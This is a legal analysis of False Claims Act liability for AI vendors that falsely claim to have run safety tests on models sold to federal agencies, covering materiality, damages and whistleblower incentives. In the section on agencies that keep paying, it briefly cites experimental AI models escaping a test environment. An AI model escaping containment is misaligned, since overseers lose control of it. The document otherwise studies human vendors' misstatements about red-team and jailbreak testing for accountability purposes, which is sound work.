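The hypothetical vendor's proposal said that the vendor runs the Fencepost test before "every release" and that every release passes. One exception would make that statement false. The release system would contain a record that customers received an update on 1 July, and the testing system would contain no Fencepost run for it. The plaintiff would not have to prove that the update would have failed the test. The vendor could not rely on *AseraCare* as a defence, because whether the test took place is not a matter of judgement. If the contract does not incorporate the proposal, the plaintiff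 would need the same kind of gap in the records for a release made before the agency signed.

The release manager knew that the test had not happened. If she had also read the proposal and knew that the invoices were going out as usual, a jury could easily find scienter based on her actual knowledge. If she had never seen the proposal, and the contracts manager had seen it but believed that testing was continuing, the vendor would have a good defence in the D.C. Circuit and a less certain one in the Fourth. It would lose most of that defence if the contracts manager had heard in August that engineers were skipping tests to meet deadlines and decided not to ask about it, but his deliberate ignorance would establish scienter only for the invoices sent after he heard.

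The vendor might also argue that the July update was a patch, not a "release". That is a reasonable reading of an undefined word, and it would be a real defence if the company's engineers had always used the word that way. But the defence would be very weak if the manager had entered the update in the company's records as "July release, Fencepost skipped".

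## Proving that the statement mattered to payment

A vendor that knowingly lied about a safety test is liable under the False Claims Act only if the lie was material to payment. While falsity and scienter depend on what the vendor did and believed, materiality depends largely on the agency, especially how its officials respond when they learn that a vendor has broken this kind of promise.

### The test in *Escobar*

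The Supreme Court said in *Escobar* that materiality concerns the effect of a misrepresentation on the recipient's likely or actual behaviour. Borrowing from the common law of fraud, the Court said a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do, or if the defendant knows or has reason to know that this particular buyer attaches importance to it, even though a reasonable person would not.

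The Court illustrated materiality with two examples. If a company sells the government guns that do not shoot, the defect is material even if no contract term says that guns must shoot. But if the government buys health services and requires the contractor to use American-made staplers, a contractor that bills without mentioning its foreign staplers has not committed fraud merely because the government could lawfully refuse to pay. The Court rejected the Justice Department's argument that the right to refuse payment was enough.

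The U.S. Department of Justice's later brief, *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021), sorts the Court's guidance into four factors and adds that no single one is necessarily decisive. The first is whether the government expressly made the requirement a condition of payment. The Court said such a designation is relevant but "not automatically dispositive".

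The second factor is whether the requirement goes to the essence of the bargain. The phrase comes from a 1931 New York case in which a land seller told the buyer about two planned streets but not about a third that might cut the property in half. This factor makes it harder to prove that the safety promises AI developers treat as most important mattered to payment. Testing whether a benefits assistant leaks claimants' data is close to the essence of what the agency bought, but testing whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon is not. The assistant will answer questions about benefits equally well whether or not the developer ran the biological test. An agency could reduce the problem by asking bidders about that test, because the winner would then have reason to know that this buyer cared about it.

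Third, the breach must not be minor or insubstantial. A vendor that ran a promised test two days late, or used 1,990 prompts instead of 2,000, has probably not committed fraud, even if it knew and said nothing.

The last factor is how the government responds when it knows that a requirement was breached. If it pays a particular claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material. If it regularly pays claims of that type despite such knowledge, and has signalled no change in position, that is also strong evidence that the requirement is not material. A plaintiff can support materiality by showing that the defendant knew the government consistently refuses to pay over this kind of breach.

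An agency can also show indifference by ignoring what a contractor submits. In *Kelly v. Serco* (2017), which the Justice Department discusses in its brief, a contractor allegedly submitted project reports in the wrong format. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not material because the Department of Homeland Security found them unhelpful and did not use them. An AI vendor could make the same argument about red-team reports that an agency collected but never opened.

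### Aerojet Rocketdyne

The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne had defence contracts that required 59 cybersecurity controls. According to the Justice Department's brief, an outside audit in 2014 found that the company fully met 5 of them, partly met 35 and failed 19. Aerojet sent several agencies a table listing 10 controls as "in place and compliant", and told the Air Force in a letter that it met most of the requirements. Brian Markus, its senior director for cybersecurity, refused in July 2015 to sign documents stating that the company now complied. Aerojet fired him that September, and he filed a qui tam suit in October. The government declined to intervene.

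In *United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered whether Markus had adequately alleged materiality. Aerojet first argued that it had told its customers it was not compliant. The court replied that a partial disclosure does not protect a company if it omits how serious the noncompliance is. A Defense Department official had read one of Aerojet's letters and concluded that compliance should be "a relatively simple matter" for the company. If Markus was right about the letter, the official had advised a contracting officer based on an incomplete and misleading account.

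Aerojet also pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA had kept giving it contracts after the investigation began, and that the Justice Department had not joined the suit. The court thought the later contracts might rest on different facts. The question was whether the misstatements were material when the government signed or paid under the earlier contracts. The government had also declined to join *Escobar*, and the Supreme Court had not treated that as relevant.

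Third, the company argued that it had sold missile defence and rocket engine technology, not cybersecurity. But the contracts allowed it to handle certain technical information only if it had the required safeguards, so a false statement about the safeguards could affect how much of the work it was able to do. Finally, Aerojet argued that the Defense Department had never expected full compliance from the industry. The court answered that how far a company fell short could still influence whether it got a contract.

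Three years later, in February 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered the evidence and left materiality for a jury. The security clauses were express terms of the contracts, and a jury could reasonably infer that the government cared about them, because it could not protect its information without knowing whether contractors complied. Aerojet had evidence that agencies bought from other companies they knew were non-compliant, but the court gave it little weight because it lacked details about how badly those companies had failed to comply.

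The ruling covered only seven of the 18 contracts Markus had listed. The court excluded six because agencies awarded them after he sued, and five because he had not proved that they contained a security clause. Some of the evidence on the remaining seven favoured Aerojet, since some officials had acknowledged its non-compliance and worked with it on a waiver. The trial opened on 26 April 2022, according to the National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement*, but the company settled for $9 million before the jury reached a verdict on whether the missing controls were material.

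### *Adams v. Dell*

Phillip Adams, an outside computer expert, alleged that Dell had sold federal agencies hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computers with an undisclosed security flaw. The control chips still contained functions for obsolete equipment such as floppy disk drives. Adams, who called the flaw a "Hardware Trojan", said an attacker could use these functions to stop the government from using its computers.

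In *Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted, for the purpose of Dell's motion to dismiss, that Adams had plausibly alleged that Dell falsely certified its computers as free from defects. The court still dismissed the case. Adams argued that agencies must keep their systems secure and so would not have bought the computers if they had known of the defect. But he had not alleged that Dell's contracts required it to follow the agencies' security policies. Those policies directed agencies to limit vulnerabilities and fix the ones they found, but did not require products without defects. Dell could help agencies do this even while selling a computer with a flaw, so a single vulnerability would not necessarily have mattered to payment.

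The court added in a footnote that agencies had continued to buy Dell computers after Adams told Justice Department lawyers about the flaw. It refused to assume that every agency knew what those lawyers knew, but considered the continued purchases "at least some evidence" against materiality.

Adams also failed on scienter. He had stressed that he found the flaw against all odds, with methods he had invented himself, which made it hard to argue that Dell must have known about it. The court rejected his proposed new complaint in March 2022, according to *Dell Secures Dismissal of Qui Tam Action* (2022), a notice from Skadden, which represented Dell.

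### Why Aerojet's case survived

The 2019 Aerojet ruling and the Dell ruling are easy to compare because both courts took the plaintiff's allegations as true. Markus could point to clauses his employer had agreed to, a long list of missing controls, and specific letters that allegedly misled specific officials. Adams could point only to one security flaw, a general warranty, and policies addressed to agencies. He had also never worked for Dell, so he could not describe what its staff had told the government.

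A newly discovered jailbreak is more like Dell's floppy disk controller than Aerojet's missing controls. Agencies buy large language models knowing that attackers can sometimes defeat any model's safeguards. A relator who shows only that a model had an undisclosed jailbreak will probably lose on materiality. If she shows that the contract listed twelve safety tests and that the vendor ran two but told the agency in writing that it had run most of them, her case looks much more like Markus's.

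The facts do not fully explain the different results. The California court discounted the government's continued dealings with Aerojet, while the Washington court counted similar conduct against Adams. The California view seems better where officials have heard only a relator's accusations. As the Justice Department says in its brief, hundreds of relators accuse contractors every year, and agencies cannot stop buying from all of them. After the Supreme Court sent *Escobar* back, the First Circuit also distinguished between knowing of allegations and knowing of an actual violation.

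### Can the government declare a promise material?

An agency that wants to avoid Adams's problem can state in the contract that a safety promise is material. The government has used such declarations in several areas, most directly for diversity programmes. An executive order of January 2025 requires contractors and grant recipients to agree that their compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment, and to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes. The law firm Kelley Drye's alert *New DEI Executive Order Signals New Potential Enforcement of The False Claims* quotes both terms. The Justice Department has since based enforcement campaigns on the certification.

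A second order, in March 2026, prescribed a clause in which the contractor "recognizes" that compliance is material under the False Claims Act. Agencies had to include the clause in contracts from 25 April, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Targets Federal Contractor DEI Discrimination* (2026). The order also instructs agencies to cancel, terminate or suspend contracts when a contractor violates the clause, according to Fox Rothschild's *Under New DEI Executive Order, Federal Contractors Risk FCA Prosecution*. If agencies follow that instruction, it may be stronger evidence of materiality than the contractor's acknowledgment.

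For AI, the relevant declaration is in the White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It tells agencies that they "should explicitly identify" certain requirements for large language models as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". The memorandum covers whether models are truthful and politically neutral, and does not tell agencies to require tests for dangerous capabilities. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

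The declaration could still affect some safety statements. The requirements are mostly for documents, and agencies must request the developer's model, system or data cards from every vendor. According to the memorandum, these cards often include identified risks, mitigations and evaluation scores. Suppose a contract designates the card as material, and the vendor supplies one that reports a red-team exercise nobody carried out. A plaintiff could argue that the designation covers the whole card. The vendor would reply that the agency wanted the card only to judge neutrality and truthfulness, so its red-team section was irrelevant. The vendor's argument is reasonable, but it would be much weaker if the agency had also used the card to assess security.

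Vought says the label is meant to support terminating a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. A vendor could therefore argue that the government expected to tolerate a first violation and pay while the vendor fixed it. How agencies apply the memorandum will matter too. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If an agency never checks the documents it has called material, it will have trouble persuading a jury that they influenced payment.

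DoD, GSA and NASA made a similar declaration about cybersecurity in a proposed rule of October 2023, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023). The rule would require contractors to report a cyber incident within eight hours and provide updates every 72 hours after that, terms to which industry objected. Its preamble, the explanatory text before the rule, states that compliance is material to eligibility and payment (Holland & Knight, 2023). Morrison Foerster's *The FAR Council's Proposed Cybersecurity Overhaul* describes this wording as a deliberate attempt to make False Claims Act liability easier to establish. A preamble is weaker evidence than a contract clause because the contractor does not sign it.

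Lawyers disagree about how much even a signed acknowledgement helps to prove materiality. Law360's *New DEI Clauses Will Reshape FCA Exposure for Contractors* describes the theory that the contractor's signature resolves the concerns in *Escobar*, then says that it arguably does not. The Supreme Court said that a misrepresentation is not material merely because the government designates a requirement as a condition of payment. It also anticipated that the government could abuse such designations by making contractors affirm compliance with the entire U.S. Code. In *Mateski v. Raytheon* (2017), a federal trial court applied this reasoning and ruled against a relator who relied on general violations of contract terms that the government had called mandatory. The California court distinguished *Mateski* from Aerojet's case.

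Contractors may also find support in Justice Thomas's concurrence in *Kousisis*, a 2025 criminal fraud case. Thomas wrote *Escobar*, and the law firm Reed Smith reads his concurrence as requiring a substantive link between a misstatement and the contract's central objectives. On that reading, labelling a diversity certification material in a software contract would not help much to prove that it is. A concurrence does not bind other courts, but this one suggests how at least one justice would approach the label.

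The government also has a good argument for relying on the label. Under the second of *Escobar*'s two routes, a fact can be material because the defendant knows that this buyer cares about it, and a vendor that signed a statement calling a requirement material can hardly claim that it did not know. The label is therefore most useful for unusual requirements, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, whose importance to a benefits agency is not obvious. It is least useful as boilerplate attached to every requirement, because a jury learns more about the agency's priorities from a contract that labels one test material and leaves the other forty requirements unlabelled.

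### When the agency knows and keeps paying

If an agency learns of a safety lapse and renews the contract anyway, the renewal can weaken a later case more than labeling the requirement a condition of payment can strengthen it. How much it weakens the case depends on what the agency knew. For example, federal officials could read in the press that OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment in July 2026. If an agency then renewed a contract with OpenAI, the company could fairly say that the agency knew about the escape, but not, on that basis alone, that the agency knew a particular statement in the company's proposal was false.

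Vendors can use this factor to protect themselves by disclosing problems fully. If a vendor tells the contracting officer that it skipped a test on the current release, and the officer pays the next invoice without comment, a suit over that invoice is very unlikely to succeed. A vague notice that "some evaluations are ongoing" would protect the vendor much less, as Aerojet's letters show.

Agencies sometimes keep paying for something they consider defective because they need it. The Justice Department's brief cites a case about supplies for American troops in a war zone, in which a federal court in Georgia held that the more essential a contract is, the weaker continued payment is as evidence that a false statement didn't matter. An agency whose staff use an AI assistant to process thousands of benefit claims a day could make a similar argument. The argument is weaker if a rival model could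 replace the assistant within a week. It is also weaker under the GSA AI clause, which lets the government suspend use at any time, so officials who chose not to suspend it will have to explain why.

An official who needs the product can still object to the breach in writing, demand the missing test by a fixed date, and withhold part of the payment. It is unclear whether demanding a correction without withholding money is enough to show that the requirement mattered to payment. In *United States v. Comstor* (2018), a court treated an agency's willingness to "work with" vendors on compliance as a sign that it might pay despite known violations. The Justice Department takes the opposite view, that the time an agency spends securing compliance shows how much the requirement matters to it. That seems right if the agency sets and enforces a deadline, but not if it sends the same reminder every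 quarter.

A related problem arises if a cloud vendor obtains its FedRAMP security authorisation by overstating its testing, and FedRAMP leaves the authorisation in place after hearing the accusation. In *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), a case about a medical device, the First Circuit held that a relator could not claim the Food and Drug Administration's approval was fraudulently obtained when the agency had heard his allegations and not withdrawn the approval. The court did not want juries to second-guess regulators. A year later, in *Campie v. Gilead*, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a drug company avoid liability for alleged fraud by relying on an approval it had allegedly obtained through that fraud. An authorisation that survived an accusation would therefore help an AI vendor less in California than in Massachusetts.

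Agencies may also react differently to the same false statement. Suppose ten agencies learn for certain that a vendor skipped a test it had promised all of them, and nine pay in full while one stops using the model for now. The vendor will say that the government regularly pays this type of claim. The tenth agency can answer that its own contract and decision are what count, and its case will be stronger if it handles more sensitive data than the others.

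### The hypothetical vendor and materiality

Assuming the contract never labeled the Fencepost test a condition of payment, the plaintiff can't use such a label against the vendor that skipped the test in July. The plaintiff still has a strong argument that the test went to the essence of the bargain, because it concerns the personal data of the claimants the assistant deals with. A skipped test for chemical weapons would be much harder to connect to this purchase.

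The untested release was in use for half the year, and the proposal had promised a test of every release before customers received it. Those facts weigh against the argument the vendor would make, that the breach was minor because it tested two releases out of three. The legal question is how the agency would probably have reacted in July if it had learned that nobody had tested the update. If the vendor finally runs the test in January and passes, with only 12 of the 2,000 prompts succeeding, the jury may feel that nothing much went wrong, but that result is at most indirect evidence of how the agency would have reacted.

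If the plaintiff claims fraudulent inducement because the vendor had also skipped a test before the agency signed, the best evidence will be in the agency's records of how it chose the winner. Suppose the evaluators gave the vendor 18 points out of 20 for data protection, citing the Fencepost test, and the runner-up lost by three points overall. That would support both materiality and the separate requirement of but-for causation. If the evaluators never mentioned the test in their notes and the vendor won on price, the claim may fail on both.

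The claim over the July update could depend on what the contracting officer does after seeing the testing logs. Suppose an engineer sends them to her on 10 October, and she confirms that the test never took place. If she then pays the October, November and December invoices in full and renews the contract, a plaintiff has little chance of recovering on those three invoices. The vendor will also argue that if the agency did not object in October, it would not have objected in July. If she instead suspends the assistant until it passes the test, her decision supports the claim on the three invoices she had already paid. If she asks the vendor about the logs and it falsely assures her that the test took place, her continued payments will be much weaker evidence that the test did not matter, because the vendor lied again to obtain them.

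## How much an AI vendor could owe

The False Claims Act sets a violator's bill by a formula:

liability = (3 × the government's damages) + (number of false claims × penalty per claim)

The federal regulation *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* (eCFR) currently sets the penalty at between $14,308 and $28,619 for each violation. The range dates from July 2025. It would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the adjustment requires. Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

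A vendor that sends one large invoice a month would owe mostly damages. Courts have disagreed about how to measure damages when a product works but the seller broke a promise about it.

### Full price or lost value

A vendor owes the most when a court sets damages at the full amount the government paid. The Second Circuit approved this measure in *Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a case against Cornell University's medical college, which had a federal grant to train researchers in the neuropsychology of HIV and AIDS. Of the 165 clinical cases that the programme's fellows saw, three involved patients with HIV. A jury found false statements in three of the college's renewal applications. The trial court set damages at everything the government paid for those three years, about $285,000, trebled them to $855,714, and added $32,000 in penalties. It also awarded the relator more than $600,000 in legal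 fees, about twice the government's loss. In a small case, a defendant can therefore pay far more than the trebled damages and penalties.

In *Feldman*, the Second Circuit reasoned that the government had received no tangible benefit from the grant and had lost its chance to fund a programme that would do the promised work. The court distinguished ordinary purchases, in which damages are the difference between what the government paid and the value of what it got. An agency that buys an AI assistant receives something tangible, so *Feldman* is a poor fit for most AI sales. It would fit a case in which a developer took a federal grant for safety research and spent the money on something else.

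The D.C. Circuit had applied the rule for ordinary purchases two years earlier. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material without properly disclosing its work for companies with an interest in the subject. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the value of SAIC's advice, and the jury set damages at the full $1.97 million that the agency had paid on the false claims. On a separate claim for breach of contract, the judge did ask the jury to consider the value of the advice, and it awarded $78.

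In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), Judge Tatel held that the first instruction was wrong. The government can recover the whole price only if it proves that what it received had no value. Otherwise, damages are the value of the service as promised minus its value as delivered. If the service has no market price, the jury subtracts what the service was worth to the government from what the government paid.

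Under the opinion, a vendor could owe damages even if its product works. The agency in SAIC's case had bargained for advice free of conflicts, so a jury could find that even technically excellent advice was worth less than promised. An agency could similarly argue that it bargained for a tested assistant, and that an untested one is worth less even if it never leaks anything. The court said SAIC must be allowed to offer evidence such as the agency's continued use of its work after learning of the conflicts, and an AI vendor could respond with similar evidence.

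Other appeals courts have also rejected the full-price theory. Justia's *Wall v. Circle C Constr., LLC* (2016) summarises a Sixth Circuit case about a contractor that built 42 army warehouses, on which some electricians received $9,916 less in total than the contract required. The government argued that the underpayment tainted all the electrical work, and won $763,000. The appeals court reduced this to $14,748, which is three times the shortfall ($29,748) minus a $15,000 settlement payment. The court wrote that actual damages must be "grounded in reality", in a passage quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Rejects DOJ's "Fairyland" Damages Calculation and Awards Actual Damages* (2016).

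According to Arnold & Porter's *Thrill of Victory and Agony of Calculating Damages* (2020), the First Circuit went further in a 2020 case and refused to treat the contract price even as a starting point. It upheld an award of zero damages because the relator had offered no other evidence of loss. *The Sixth Circuit Deals a $657 Million Reminder*, a law firm's commentary, describes a much larger case in which the Justice Department had the same problem. Its award against United Technologies failed on appeal partly because the government had not established the contract's fair market value.

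A vendor that skipped a safety test could cite the warehouse case to argue that the agency received its assistant and lost only what the test would have cost. One weakness in this argument is that a test for data leaks may be the agency's best evidence that the assistant is safe to use, whereas electricians' wages don't affect whether a warehouse stands up.

### The hypothetical vendor's bill

The vendor that skipped the Fencepost test charged $20 million for the year in twelve invoices. The table assumes that the plaintiff proves fraudulent inducement, which makes all twelve invoices false. In the last row, the price is one dollar, billed once.

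| Measure of loss | Government's loss | Loss × 3 | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | $20,000,000 | $60,000,000 | 12 × $14,308 to $28,619 = $171,696 to $343,428 | $60.17 million to $60.34 million |
| Product worth 10 percent less than promised | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $6.17 million to $6.34 million |
| Full price of a one-dollar contract | $1 | $3 | 1 × $14,308 to $28,619 | $14,311 to $28,622 |

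If the plaintiff can challenge only the six invoices that followed the July update, the first two totals fall by half, to about $30 million and $3 million.

After the D.C. Circuit's decision, the second row is a more realistic guide than the first, but the plaintiff would have to prove the 10 percent figure. The best evidence would be a market price for the missing assurance. If the vendor sold a tested edition of the assistant for $50 a seat and an untested one for $45, the difference would be 10 percent. Without such a comparison, both sides would probably hire experts, and a jury could reasonably accept anything from almost nothing to a large part of the price. If the court instead measured the loss by the cost of the missing test, and the test cost $50,000, the trebled damages would be $150,000, less than the minimum penalties on twelve invoices.

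The amount owed also depends on whether the assistant's value is subtracted before or after trebling. The table subtracts it first, which gives 3 × ($20 million − $18 million) = $6 million. According to *Measuring Damages In FCA Fraudulent Inducement Cases*, an article by the law firm Vorys, most courts also subtract first, but the Fifth Circuit has favoured trebling first. That would give (3 × $20 million) − $18 million = $42 million, seven times as much. The Sixth Circuit's warehouse calculation shows why the two methods are easy to confuse, since the court subtracted the $15,000 after trebling. But that money was compensation for the fraud, whereas the value of a working assistant determines the size of the loss itself.

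### One-dollar contracts

Agencies have signed contracts like the one in the last row of the table. In August 2025, GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Six days later, it announced a $1 offer from Anthropic to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). By the end of the month, Google was offering Gemini for 47 cents per agency (GSA, 2025).

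A plaintiff could argue that a false safety statement in such a sale cost the government far more than a dollar. In *Bornstein*, the Supreme Court defined damages as the market value the goods would have had at the promised quality, minus the market value of the goods the government received. If an assistant would have been worth $20 million as promised and was worth $18 million as delivered, the loss under that formula is $2 million, whatever the agency paid. In its 2026 announcement of a new agreement with OpenAI, GSA claims savings of about $1.4 billion from its AI deals, which gives some support to the idea that the price was far below the value.

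The vendor would answer that an agency that paid a dollar cannot have lost more than a dollar. Tatel's opinion helps the vendor because it requires the government to show both that the false claims led it to make payments it would otherwise have withheld and that it received less than it thought it was buying. The vendor would probably win this argument, though the plaintiff has a respectable case under *Bornstein*.

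When damages are negligible, the amount owed depends mostly on the number of claims. A vendor that sent one-dollar invoices to 100 agencies, all induced by the same false test report, would owe $300 in trebled damages and between $1.43 million and $2.86 million in penalties. Health care fraud often involves many small claims, and penalties there can be comparable to damages. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that a March judgment of about $31 million against a salesman accused of taking part in a pharmacy kickback scheme included $14.7 million in penalties.

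Courts can penalise false statements as well as false invoices. The jury in the SAIC case found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the judgment included $577,500 in penalties, or $7,500 for each of the 77. The D.C. Circuit later vacated that judgment. An AI vendor that supported a few invoices with a long series of false test reports could therefore face more penalties than it has invoices.

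### What agencies pay now

Some of the nominal prices have ended. OpenAI's new agreement, due to take effect on 1 October 2026, charges agencies by usage, at half the usual price per token (the unit of text developers bill by). Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports a similar deal for Claude at 40 percent off. Neither agreement requires a minimum purchase. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list for agencies updated in late November 2026, still lists Gemini for 47 cents, xAI's Grok for 42 cents and Perplexity's search assistant for 25 cents per agency. All three offers end in February or March 2027.

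Under usage-based pricing, a vendor's potential liability grows with its sales. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. If a vendor made a false statement about testing during the one-dollar period and repeats it to win usage-based work, every month of heavier use adds to the possible damages.

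The defence contracts are larger. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. If the Pentagon paid one of these companies the full $200 million and a court used the full-price measure, trebled damages would be $600 million. If the court instead found a loss of 10 percent of the price, trebled damages would be $60 million. Damages would be lower if the Pentagon spent less than the $200 million ceiling. Fina and Suzor report that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but these figures also show what agencies could spend, not what they paid.

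Whether such sums would deter a vendor depends on its size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would take in $600 million in about three weeks, $60 million in about two days, and $6 million in a little over five hours. A $6 million judgment could bankrupt a startup whose only large customer is a federal agency. The formula is therefore a much greater threat to small vendors than to the developers whose models are most likely to have dangerous capabilities, unless those developers sell a great deal to the government.

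### What defendants have paid

Settlements in the cybersecurity cases have been far smaller than the full-price measure would produce. Hogan Lovells compares three of them with the contract values alleged in each case.

| Defendant | Settlement | Alleged value of government contracts | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon | $8.4 million | More than $30 billion | Less than 0.03 percent |
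| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | More than $100 million | Less than 5 percent |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | More than $1.6 billion | Less than 0.06 percent |

In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that what the Defense Department received was of "diminished or no value". Hogan Lovells infers from the small settlement that the government in effect accepted that it had received something useful. That is plausible, particularly since the work was itself cybersecurity research, where poor security might have been expected to matter most. But the percentages exaggerate the leniency. The contract values come from accusers, who have reason to choose large numbers, and they may include contracts unaffected by the alleged misconduct. Georgia Tech had also challenged the government's case in court, so the low figure could reflect the government's risk of losing as well as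 a low estimate of its loss.

A better comparison is between the settlement and the government's estimated loss. Settlement agreements often label part of the payment as restitution, which approximates that loss before any multiplier. Illumina's $9.8 million settlement included $4.3 million in restitution, so the company paid about 2.3 times the loss rather than three times. At that multiple, the hypothetical vendor with a 10 percent loss would pay about $4.6 million. The multiple comes from a single settlement, though, and the parties presumably negotiated the restitution amount too.

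A recent case outside computing is a closer match for a skipped safety test. In February 2026, two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations about federally funded roads in Ohio. According to Gibson Dunn's update, they had allegedly skipped required tests of their asphalt mixes for more than a decade and submitted results copied from earlier reports. The companies agreed to pay even though the roads were presumably usable. An AI vendor that copied last year's red-team results into this year's report could face similar allegations.

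The Department can also obtain large sums over promises unrelated to whether a product works. In April 2026 a technology company paid about $17.1 million to settle allegations that its employment practices broke the anti-discrimination terms of its federal contracts. Gibson Dunn notes that the agreement, unusually, described the amount as covering both damages and penalties.

### Reductions, small cases and excessive fines

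A court may award as little as double damages, instead of triple, if the violator gives the government all the information it has within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any legal action begins. For the hypothetical vendor, damages could fall from $60 million to $40 million on the full-price measure, or from $6 million to $4 million if the product was worth 10 percent less than its price. On a one-dollar contract, they could fall from $3 to $2.

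The Administrative False Claims Act, which Congress expanded and renamed in December 2024, lets agencies pursue false claims of up to $1 million through their own hearings instead of a federal lawsuit, if the Justice Department approves. They can seek up to twice the amount of the claim plus a penalty. The eCFR lists the penalty under the law's old name, the Program Fraud Civil Remedies Act, with a maximum of $14,308 per false claim or false statement. The hypothetical vendor's monthly invoices of $1.67 million are too large for this procedure, but the one-dollar contracts are well under the limit. An agency that caught a vendor lying in a signed test report could seek a modest penalty without persuading prosecutors to spend years on a lawsuit over a small sum.

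The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines may limit penalties that far exceed the government's loss. The Supreme Court interprets excessive fines as those grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. SAIC raised this objection to its $6.5 million judgment, but the D.C. Circuit vacated the fraud verdict and did not decide the point. The Eleventh Circuit decided it in *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), where a medical practice had submitted 214 false claims that cost the government $755.54. The court upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million, nearly all of it penalties. On that reasoning, a vendor that owed $28,619 over a one-dollar contract would be unlikely to get a reduction, even though its penalty would be larger in proportion to the loss.

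### Damages and harm

The formula does not measure how dangerous a false safety statement was. The Act trebles the damages "which the Government sustains", so other people's losses do not count. Suppose the untested July update let a thief extract the records of 400,000 benefit claimants. The claimants' losses from identity theft would not increase the vendor's damages. The leak would help the plaintiff show that the assistant was worth less than the agency paid, but even if it was worthless, the damages would normally be no more than three times its price.

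The gap is wider for dangerous capabilities. A vendor might falsely tell an agency that it had tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the agency paid one 47-cent invoice, and a court found the statement material but limited damages to the price, the vendor would owe at most $28,620.41. A vendor that lied about testing a harmless writing tool under a $20 million contract could owe $60 million.

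## Who brings the cases: whistleblowers and the Justice Department

A vendor pays damages under the False Claims Act only if someone sues. An agency can test a vendor's model itself to see how it behaves now, but it can't learn that way whether the vendor ran a promised test last July. That evidence will probably have to come from someone who worked for the vendor, as it did in most of the cybersecurity cases.

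Philip Root, the whistleblower behind the November 2026 settlement with ILC Dover over cloud storage and missing security plans, had been the company's director of cybersecurity. Starks reports that he will receive $2.35 million of the $13 million settlement. That is 18.1 percent, in the lower half of the 15 to 25 percent range for cases the government takes over. Erica Lenore's share of the Illumina settlement was $1.9 million, or 19.4 percent. Root's equivalent at an AI developer might be the head of red-teaming or the manager who approves system cards.

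At Root's percentage, a relator who sued the hypothetical vendor would receive about $1.1 million if the court found the assistant worth 10 percent less than its price. If the agency had paid one dollar, the relator would receive about $2,600 to $5,200, nearly all of it from the penalty. A researcher at a leading developer could easily have more than that at stake in unvested shares. The Act therefore gives insiders little financial reason to report even serious false statements in the cheapest government deals.

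Lawyers have a separate incentive, because a losing defendant pays the relator's legal fees. A lawyer who is confident of winning could therefore take a case with small damages. Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026), a law firm's podcast, describes a recent South Carolina trial over support services at American bases in Afghanistan. The jury awarded $15 million, which trebled to $45 million, and the relators then asked for more than $96 million in fees and costs. The host, Jonathan Porter, predicted that the court would award less.

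### Filings and deterrence

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before and the most in any year, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened 401 investigations. Qui tam suits, including ones from earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Gibson Dunn reports that whistleblowers had filed more than 780 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2026 by April.

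Many of these relators are outsiders. Abe Souza, a former federal prosecutor, said on the Husch Blackwell podcast that data miners, companies that search public records for signs of fraud, had filed more than 45 percent of all qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024. One such sign is affiliated businesses that each took a pandemic loan. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, an analysis by TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, finds that almost all the growth in filings came from outside health care and defence.

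If data miners filed 45 percent of the suits in 2025, everyone else filed about 710. *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026), a critical blog post from Bureaucracy Times, puts the total for 2023 at 712, so reporting by insiders may hardly have grown. Data miners are unlikely to replace insiders in AI cases, because no public dataset records whether a vendor ran its red-team tests.

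Some of the record recoveries may also never be collected. TAF Coalition attributes $2.29 billion to suits that the government had declined to join, and much of that consists of judgments still on appeal, including one of $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Relators received only about $330 million, or 6.2 percent of the qui tam total, partly because they don't receive their share of a judgment until the appeal is over.

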